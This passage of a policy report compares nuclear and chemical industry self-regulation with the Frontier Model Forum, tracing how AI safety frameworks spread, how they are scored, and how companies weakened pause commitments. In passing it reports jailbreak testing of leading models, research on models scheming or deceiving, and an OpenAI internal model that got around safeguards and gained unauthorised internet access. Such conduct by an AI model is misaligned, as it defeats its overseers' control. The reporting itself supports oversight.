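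According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, the chemical distributors' association removed three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and later removed nine more for refusing an on-site audit. Responsible Care's sponsor said it had never expelled a member, although some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. The distributors were stricter largely because the chemical manufacturers that supplied them were already inspecting them, each in its own way, and the distributors preferred a single audit that all the manufacturers would accept. Big customers of AI developers, such as governments, could apply similar pressure by refusing to buy from developers that haven't been audited.

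### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) dates from 1979, when a presidential panel recommended it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The main account of its work is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The book draws on well over 100 interviews and describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a striking improvement after it.

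The system centres on inspection. INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Its own staff and engineers on loan from other operators watch a plant at work, interview its staff and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO shows the grades to all the member companies' chief executives at a closed meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose business that plant endangers. A nuclear executive told Claims Journal for *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that chief executives are "really challenged by their peers". Another said that executives return a call from INPO's chief executive immediately.

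A poor grade from INPO can also raise a company's insurance premiums, even if nobody outside the industry hears about the grade. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far this pressure could go, and how slowly it could work. INPO had privately criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, paid $485,000 in civil penalties for violations between 1983 and 1987, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Neither the criticism nor the penalties fixed the plant's problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sharply criticised the company's management and its recovery plan,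 and the chief executive and president left in 1988, probably in part because of that criticism.

That power made INPO's warnings more credible in other cases too. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In 2010, a US commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal that such a body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

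The regulator also had weaknesses. According to *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made. The threat of regulation puts less pressure on companies to police themselves if the regulator doesn't check their claims.

Critics also object to INPO's secrecy. INPO keeps its plant reports and grades confidential on the theory that operators will be more open about mistakes if the press and the courts cannot use the reports. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a US appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. Confidentiality may well make inspections more honest, but people who live near a badly graded plant cannot find out its grade, and outsiders cannot check whether INPO is too lenient.

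It is also hard to say how much INPO contributed to nuclear safety. World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that INPO's leaders credited self-regulation before the oil spill commission, but they were hardly neutral. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, while operators were gaining experience. Every US nuclear operator joined INPO, so unlike with Responsible Care, there are no non-members for comparison. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO changed managers' behaviour, but they cannot measure how much it reduced the chance of a meltdown.

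### How AI developers compare

| Feature | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared accident risk | High: Bhopal hurt the whole industry | Very high: one accident threatened every operator | Probably high, but untested by a major disaster |
| Measurable outcomes | Good public data on emissions and serious accidents | Grades and operating records, but meltdowns are too rare to count | Safety tests, but no common record of harm |
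| Inspection | Self-assessment, then outside audits of management systems | Site visits about every two years | No published inspection scheme in the Frontier Model Forum; some voluntary government testing |
| Sanctions | Expulsion in theory, none reported | Peer pressure, insurance costs, disclosure to the regulator | Loss of membership and shared information |
| Regulator in reserve | Yes, but with gaps in what the law covered | Yes, with power to close a plant | Binding rules in the EU, California and New York; no US federal regulator with power to block a model |

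The Frontier Model Forum looks more like early Responsible Care than INPO in its approach to inspection and sanctions. The chemical industry's results suggest that such a body will help most with precautions its members already want, such as protecting their models from theft. They give much less reason to expect it to make a company delay a profitable release.

Shared risk gives AI developers a motive to cooperate but does not guarantee that they will make their products safer. Barnett and King found that after the chemical industry formed its programme, an accident at one company did less damage to the others. Members gained this protection, which they had wanted, during a period when they were cutting pollution no faster than their rivals. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* found that chemical companies took part to keep a generally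 useful programme going, rather than for benefits that only members received. This fits the theory that some companies will contribute while others free ride.

AI is also much harder to study. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 yearly observations of plants and found only 304 serious accidents in them. The Frontier Model Forum has six members and is less than four years old, so its history covers fewer than twenty-five company-years. That is too little to estimate the forum's effect on rare disasters, even if governments kept a perfect record of harm from AI. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because outsiders lacked the data, and AI is one of those industries.

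Nuclear power is a poor comparison because AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Most American utilities had regional monopolies in INPO's early years, so an operator lost few customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. INPO also covers every US nuclear operator, while xAI and the Chinese developers are outside the forum. Reactors change little between inspections, whereas an AI developer may release several new models in that time.

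Nuclear operators and AI developers also differ in their responsibility for accidents. A nuclear operator runs its own plant and can shut it down. Much of the danger from AI comes from what other people do with a model after its release, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Inspecting a developer's offices every two years would not control that risk.

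However, AI developers may be easier to police than chemical companies. Only a few are at the frontier, so they can watch one another closely, as nuclear operators did. Outsiders can also test some safeguards by using the products, which they could not have done with a reactor. FAR.AI, for example, tried to jailbreak four leading models.

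## Have safety practices spread from leading AI developers to slower ones?

The number of AI companies with a published safety framework grew from one in September 2023 to twelve by December 2025, though Mistral and the main Chinese developers still have none. The detailed practices inside the frameworks have spread much less than the frameworks themselves. The dates suggest that a promise made at a government summit in Seoul did more to get slower companies to publish than membership of the Frontier Model Forum did. The forum may still have made its members' frameworks more complete.

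### From one framework to twelve

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023. Anthropic developed it with METR, which proposed similar policies for other developers later that month. These policies link safeguards to capabilities, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces how this link became known as an "if-then commitment". Such commitments appealed partly because people could support them without agreeing on how soon the danger would arrive.

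OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were already asking for something similar. Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored the replies against 42 practices. No company got more than 82%. Google DeepMind got 75%, losing marks mainly because it was still preparing its policy on managing the risks of future models. Meta got 48%. Amazon and Meta had therefore publicly described their safety practices at a government's request more than six months before they joined the forum.

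Companies turned this request into a firmer promise at the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They agreed to publish a framework for severe risks in time for the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. Four more companies signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions on 7 February 2025.

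Two smaller companies, the American start-up Magic and South Korea's Naver, published frameworks in 2024. The other seven of the twelve came out in 2025, most of them within days of the Paris summit. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025.

| Company | Joined the forum | Signed the Seoul commitments | First published a framework | EU legal duties began |
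|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | December 2023 | August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | July 2023 | May 2024 | May 2024 | August 2025 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 | Depends on model size |
| Meta | May 2024 | May 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | May 2024 | February 2025 | Depends on model size |
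| xAI | No | May 2024 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | August 2025 |
| G42 (UAE) | No | May 2024 | February 2025 | Depends on model size |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | May 2024 | February 2025 | Depends on model size |
| Naver | No | May 2024 | 2024 | Depends on model size |
| Magic | No | Later | 2024 | Depends on model size |
| NVIDIA | No | Later | 2025 | Depends on model size |
| Mistral (France) | No | May 2024 | None | Depends on model size |
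| Zhipu, now Z.ai (China) | No | May 2024 | None | Depends on model size |
| Alibaba (China) | No | No | None | Depends on model size |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | None | Depends on model size |

The last column gives the month when the EU AI Act's duties for the largest general-purpose models took effect. California's law, which requires large developers to publish a framework, followed in January 2026.

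Some companies did not keep their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Some of these companies may have unpublished frameworks, because developers following the EU Code of Practice send theirs to the EU's AI Office.

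In China, a research institute has so far gone further than commercial developers in adopting a risk management framework. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published one in 2025, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* uses it to test recent models for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. Chinese companies follow national rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that these rules made them more accountable than Western companies on some measures. A government may therefore still closely supervise a company that has no framework. But without frameworks from Alibaba or DeepSeek, outsiders can't see which capabilities would make either company hold back a model.

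### How much of the content has spread

METR's comparison of the frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has grown along with their number, from three policies in the original August 2024 edition to twelve in the December 2025 edition. The later edition checks each policy for nine elements. The table below also splits the results by forum membership.

| Element | Six forum members | Six non-members |
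|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 6 | 3 |
| Protecting the trained model from theft | 6 | 5 |
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 6 | 1 |
| A timetable for testing | 6 | 3 |
| Internal or external oversight | 6 | 6 |
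| A process for updating the policy | 6 | 6 |

Members' frameworks together contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, and non-members' contain 36. The only element missing among members is conditions for halting development, which Amazon's framework lacks. Among non-members, G42 has all nine elements and Cohere has only four.

Companies' frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. Anthropic's covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and it leaves out risks from models acting autonomously because the company considers the research on them too immature. That may be reasonable for a company whose models are less capable, but counting frameworks still overstates how far protection against the most severe risks has spread.

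METR records only whether an element is present. The French non-profit SaferAI tries to measure how much each framework commits a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0% if the company doesn't mention it and 100% if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. The final score gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

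The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Companies did especially badly at setting a maximum acceptable level of risk, and hardly any had a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by adding up the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its rivals' best practices would have scored 51%, almost three times the median. For governance, the ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%. Only Anthropic documented something like a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Large companies in other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain why so few AI developers have adopted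 these roles. The companies probably lack an incentive to create a post whose holder could obstruct a release.

These scores rate documents, so a company with an impressive framework would score well even if it ignored the framework, and a company with a thin one would score badly even if its staff were careful. A company also gets credit for describing a process, whether or not the process is good. The scores come from a March 2026 revision, but they rate Anthropic's policy from before the company rewrote it that February.

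### The gap between the best and worst

The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of practices. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and harms that products have already caused. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute converted their grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), then averaged them within each area and across the six.

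| Rating | Companies | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | 6 | Anthropic, C | Meta, F |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | 8 | 2.67 | 0.98 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, 2.66 | Mistral, 0.33 |
| SaferAI, 2025 | 5 | Anthropic, 35% | xAI, 18% |
| SaferAI, March 2026 revision | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |

The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The best score barely changed between the last two editions of the index, but the worst fell sharply, partly because Mistral was added. Among the eight companies in both editions, the gap between best and worst still grew from 1.69 points to 2.19. The July edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use and brought in a new expert, so these changes may explain part of the wider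 gap. Still, the slowest companies show no sign of catching up in these scores.

SaferAI's results are similar. The five companies it scored in 2025 ranged from 35% to 18%, and the same five now range from 34% to 16%. SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, can't be compared with these because they were grades out of 5, according to SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, and drew on research papers and test results as well as frameworks. Chow (2024) reported that xAI also came last in those first ratings.

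Meta is the best example in these ratings of a slower company improving. It rose from sixth to fourth in the index between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta had added detail to its framework and run more internal and external tests. At xAI, the index's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking the company's thresholds to release decisions.

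The four forum members in the July index took the top four places, but the index left out two other members, Amazon and Microsoft, and Meta had been a member for months when it received its failing grade in 2024. Companies also gain credit on some indicators for cooperating with particular initiatives, such as by signing the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's survey or endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A forum member that signs many such documents could therefore rank higher without making its models any safer.

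Another scoreboard, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025), did include Microsoft. It gave the most weight to testing for dangerous capabilities and to preventing models from scheming against their developers. In July 2025 Anthropic led with 27%, while Microsoft, a founder of the forum, had 3%, the same as xAI. For preventing misuse, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek all scored zero, and the leader had only 12%. These scores are one researcher's judgement and are more than a year old, but they suggest that two years in the forum had not brought Microsoft close to the leaders.

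Some practices have barely spread. Of the nine companies in the July 2026 index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. None had run a controlled experiment on its flagship model to test whether access made people better at causing serious harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

Weaker standards can spread between companies too. The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all members of the forum, had loosened earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies judge their own risks against those of their rivals, standards could fall across the group.

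### What made slower companies publish?

Neither Amazon nor Meta had a framework when it joined the forum on 20 May 2024, and both published one within nine months. Both also signed the Seoul commitments the day after they joined, so it's impossible to tell from their dates alone whether the forum or the summit had the effect.

The deadline set at Seoul explains when other companies published their frameworks much better than forum membership does. G42, Cohere and xAI signed at Seoul without joining the forum, and they also released frameworks in February 2025, although xAI's was a draft. Microsoft published its first framework that same month, more than eighteen months after it joined the forum in July 2023. If membership had been the main cause, Microsoft should have published earlier and the non-members later.

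The deadline can't be the whole explanation, because several signatories missed it and still have no framework. All six forum members published one, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before Seoul, so a fair comparison leaves them out. That leaves three members, all of which published, to compare with the fourteen non-members. The difference may well be luck, because three companies drawn at random from those seventeen would all be ones that published about 12% of the time.

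It may also reflect the forum's entry conditions, which require applicants to have a record on safety. Amazon and Meta were therefore more likely than a typical developer to publish a framework even if they had never joined. They are also much richer than Cohere or Magic and have more staff to write one. Companies also chose whether to sign the Seoul commitments, and those that didn't intend to write a framework had good reason not to sign.

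Membership in the forum may have affected what companies wrote in their frameworks. In METR's comparison, the three members that published in February 2025 (Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) together have 26 of a possible 27 elements, while the three non-members that published that month (G42, Cohere and xAI) have 19. The forum had released a brief on the components of a framework on 8 November 2024, and this brief could have helped its members cover more of the elements.

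The difference is smaller on SaferAI's more demanding scale, where the three members average 19% and the three non-members 16%. Without G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, the other two non-members average 12%. Six companies are too few to settle the question, but the pattern is what one would expect if the forum gave members a good checklist and let each decide how much to promise.

Imitation probably explains much of the early spread. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, before the forum had issued any guidance and before the Seoul summit. The details have also converged. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, G42 and Magic all describe a biological threshold at which a model gives a person with little or no specialist training enough help to make a dangerous weapon. G42 and Magic published their versions before the forum released a brief in May 2025 on what it called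 an emerging industry consensus about such a threshold. They could have copied other companies' public documents, or drawn on METR's work and government guidance.

People who change jobs can carry practices with them, but there is little evidence that this drove the spread of frameworks. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before either company had a framework. Checking whether it did would require knowing who drafted each framework and where they had worked before.

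Customers and business partners could also press a company to publish a framework. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, ten months before G42 released its unusually complete framework. An investor of that size would have had a strong interest in how G42 managed its risks. But G42 had also made a promise at Seoul and had help from SaferAI, so the investment is only one possible cause.

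Law doesn't directly explain most first publications, because nearly all the frameworks existed before the EU's duties began in August 2025. Companies could anticipate those duties, however, because the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024. The influence of law is clearer in later documents. xAI finished its framework in the month the EU duties began, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on the early voluntary frameworks. A practice that began at one company can therefore become a legal duty for others, including companies that never joined the forum.

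### The forum's "key role"

The Frontier Model Forum claims in its annual report that it "played a key role in pioneering" these frameworks. The dates don't support this if pioneering means inventing the frameworks or using them first. Anthropic and METR had produced the first one by September 2023, when the forum was two months old and had published nothing. According to its list of publications, the forum released its first brief on the components of a framework after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver had published theirs. It began publishing detailed technical reports in April 2025, after the rush before the Paris summit.

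The claim is more reasonable as a description of what came next. The forum collected practices that companies had developed separately and published reports on how to test capabilities, set thresholds, add safeguards and use outside assessors. It also ran working groups, where members may have seen one another's ideas long before they were public. Publication dates would not show that influence. But the forum's own *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the core components of a framework as in line with the Seoul commitments, which supports the view that the summit set the common pattern.

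Researchers outside the forum use its guidance. METR lists the forum's brief on components as a resource for companies, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the forum's report on thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also cite the forum's work. Slower developers could learn from the guidance without joining, since it is free and public, but citations by researchers don't show that any have. Better evidence would be a non-member that added a test or a safeguard and credited the forum's guidance.

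The forum's scheme for rating jailbreaks may have spread from one developer to others. In mid-2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale that it had been developing with partners in its Glasswing project. It published the draft as it brought back Claude Fable 5, a model that the US government had ordered it to suspend. The forum released its own Version 1.0 in November, and Ferreira covered it on the 10th. This version appears to build on Anthropic's draft. If so, a method that began at one company won public support from five of the forum's six members within a few months.

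Two other members, Amazon and Google DeepMind, said in the Frontier Model Forum's announcement that they had contributed to the rating scheme. This is useful evidence of cooperation, especially since FAR.AI found Google's safeguards cheap to break. It isn't yet evidence of safer models, because a company can support a rating scheme without fixing the weaknesses it reveals.

Non-members have had less than a month to adopt the scheme, so it means little that none is known to have done so. They can comment on it until 21 December 2026, and the forum has promised to add relevant suggestions to the next version. A company can apply the ratings to its own models without joining the forum. xAI, whose safeguards were also easy to break in FAR.AI's tests, may have the most to gain.

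## Do the published practices bind companies, or mainly protect their reputations?

AI developers have kept some of their safety promises, including a few that cost them money, but several weakened their promises as keeping them became more burdensome. Outsiders mostly have to judge from what the companies publish, so they can more easily tell whether a company can document a practice than whether it follows that practice.

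### Compliance with the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including those that joined later. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports the results of its safety tests. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

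The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which signed about a year after the first group, did worst with 13%.

Companies performed worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but 17% fits its scores for individual companies. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The best average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that made no such products passed automatically.

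The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This comparison is slightly circular, because forum membership could earn a company the point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. But that point adds only about 3 percentage points. A bigger problem is that all six members were also among the first seven companies to sign. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, but one company is too few to separate the effect of membership from that of signing early.

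The scores may understate what some companies do, since only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well without publishing how. Other scores were generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues also had no record of what the companies were doing before they signed, so a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything.

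A company can also keep most of a broad promise while doing little about the worst risks. Microsoft scored 73% here but only 3% on AI Lab Watch, which focused on those risks.

### Late reports and rewritten frameworks

Google, OpenAI and xAI each departed from promised practice in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published its model card, the document that reports a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI said in its February draft framework that it would finish the document within three months, but it took six.

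Google and OpenAI both based their explanations on their own view of which releases count. The White House commitments left room for this because the first version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A developer could therefore release a widely used but less advanced model without breaking the commitments.

Companies can also change their commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks. About three-quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. The table shows the 2025 and 2026 revisions by forum members that Zhu traced, along with two by xAI.

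| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes the company's own account left out entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 10 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 13 of 32 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 3 of 27 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 27 of 86 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 34 of 81 |
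| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 13 of 21 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

The three-quarters figure leaves out new commitments. If these count as improvements, weakenings make up just under half of all the changes in the twelve revisions, and Meta's rewrite looks like a clear gain. But counting changes gives a new reporting procedure the same weight as a dropped promise to stop training, so neither figure shows whether a framework became safer overall.

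Some revisions made specific provisions vaguer or weaker. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The newer text refers only to "historical rates", which is harder to check, although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had committed to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. It later made outside testing discretionary, and did not mention this among the twelve items in its list of changes.

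Companies were also more open about strengthening their commitments than about weakening them. Their accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't conclude that companies meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write these accounts may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures. AI models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Repeat runs agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had announced the change, so the finding about weakening is more reliable than the one about disclosure.

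### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than that developer's.

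The clause's rationale is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little misuse if an attacker can get the same help from another. That is true only if the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to obtain, and OpenAI decides whether it is. Although the careless rival would already have lowered the industry's minimum standard, the clause would let a more careful company weaken its own safeguards towards that minimum, which would give attackers more poorly protected models to choose from.

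Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to GovAI, its first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the original text, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, regardless of what anyone else did.

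Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps version 3.0's separation between what the company will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in one situation. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead, so it would not apply in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

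In the introduction to the policy, Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that newer models were out before they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that the strictest security standard it might have needed was, according to the research organisation RAND, "currently not possible".

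These are serious arguments, but the company could have foreseen the competitive one in 2023, when it made the promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust such commitments from any lab. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to stop. A commitment that a company can withdraw at that point gives outsiders little assurance about the most dangerous models.

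The old policy did affect Anthropic's conduct at a lower level of risk. To meet its own standard, the company built classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. That motive is the company's own account, but FAR.AI later found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 held, which suggests that the work was real. The promise seems to have worked while Anthropic could keep it at what it described as a reasonable cost.

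The new policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls non-binding. It met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, and Anthropic itself judged whether the method met that standard.

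Outside review is limited. Anthropic's policy requires it for a risk report if the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and if the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic briefs on its risk reports, can also request a review, and that review may be private. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its models are safe. Other developers' frameworks are no easier to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks, and no standardised audits.

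### What the forum can do to a member

Expulsion is the most obvious penalty the Frontier Model Forum could impose, though its published entry conditions don't mention it. The forum has announced no departures, including expulsions, but it could have warned a member privately.

The four members that loosened their promises to pause may not have broken any forum rule. To join, a company must have a process for delaying a release, and it still meets that condition if it rewrites its policy so that it rarely has to use the process. Members also supply the forum's directors, so a case against one member would go before representatives of its competitors, some of which have made similar changes.

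### Restraint that costs money

Companies have sometimes delayed development without a rule requiring it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic wanted the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and might extend the delay beyond January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

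Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic made the decision itself, and neither the forum nor the planned Standards Authority was responsible for it. The pause went beyond what Anthropic's loosened policy required, so a company's conduct can be stricter than its documents as well as laxer.

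The six-week delay probably had little effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the postponement. It is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of better security, which was one of the main reasons for the delay.

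Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. This may matter more. Lifland expects that keeping to the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. But Anthropic has adopted the waiting period only as an experiment.

It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Other news may explain some of the rise, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. If investors reward caution, companies have a reason to be cautious even without binding promises, but the delay is then weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a real sacrifice. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of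 its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

OpenAI has slowed down too, though in response to incidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had forced the company to pause training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September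 that such pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies instead of case-by-case decisions.

### Does membership buy unearned trust?

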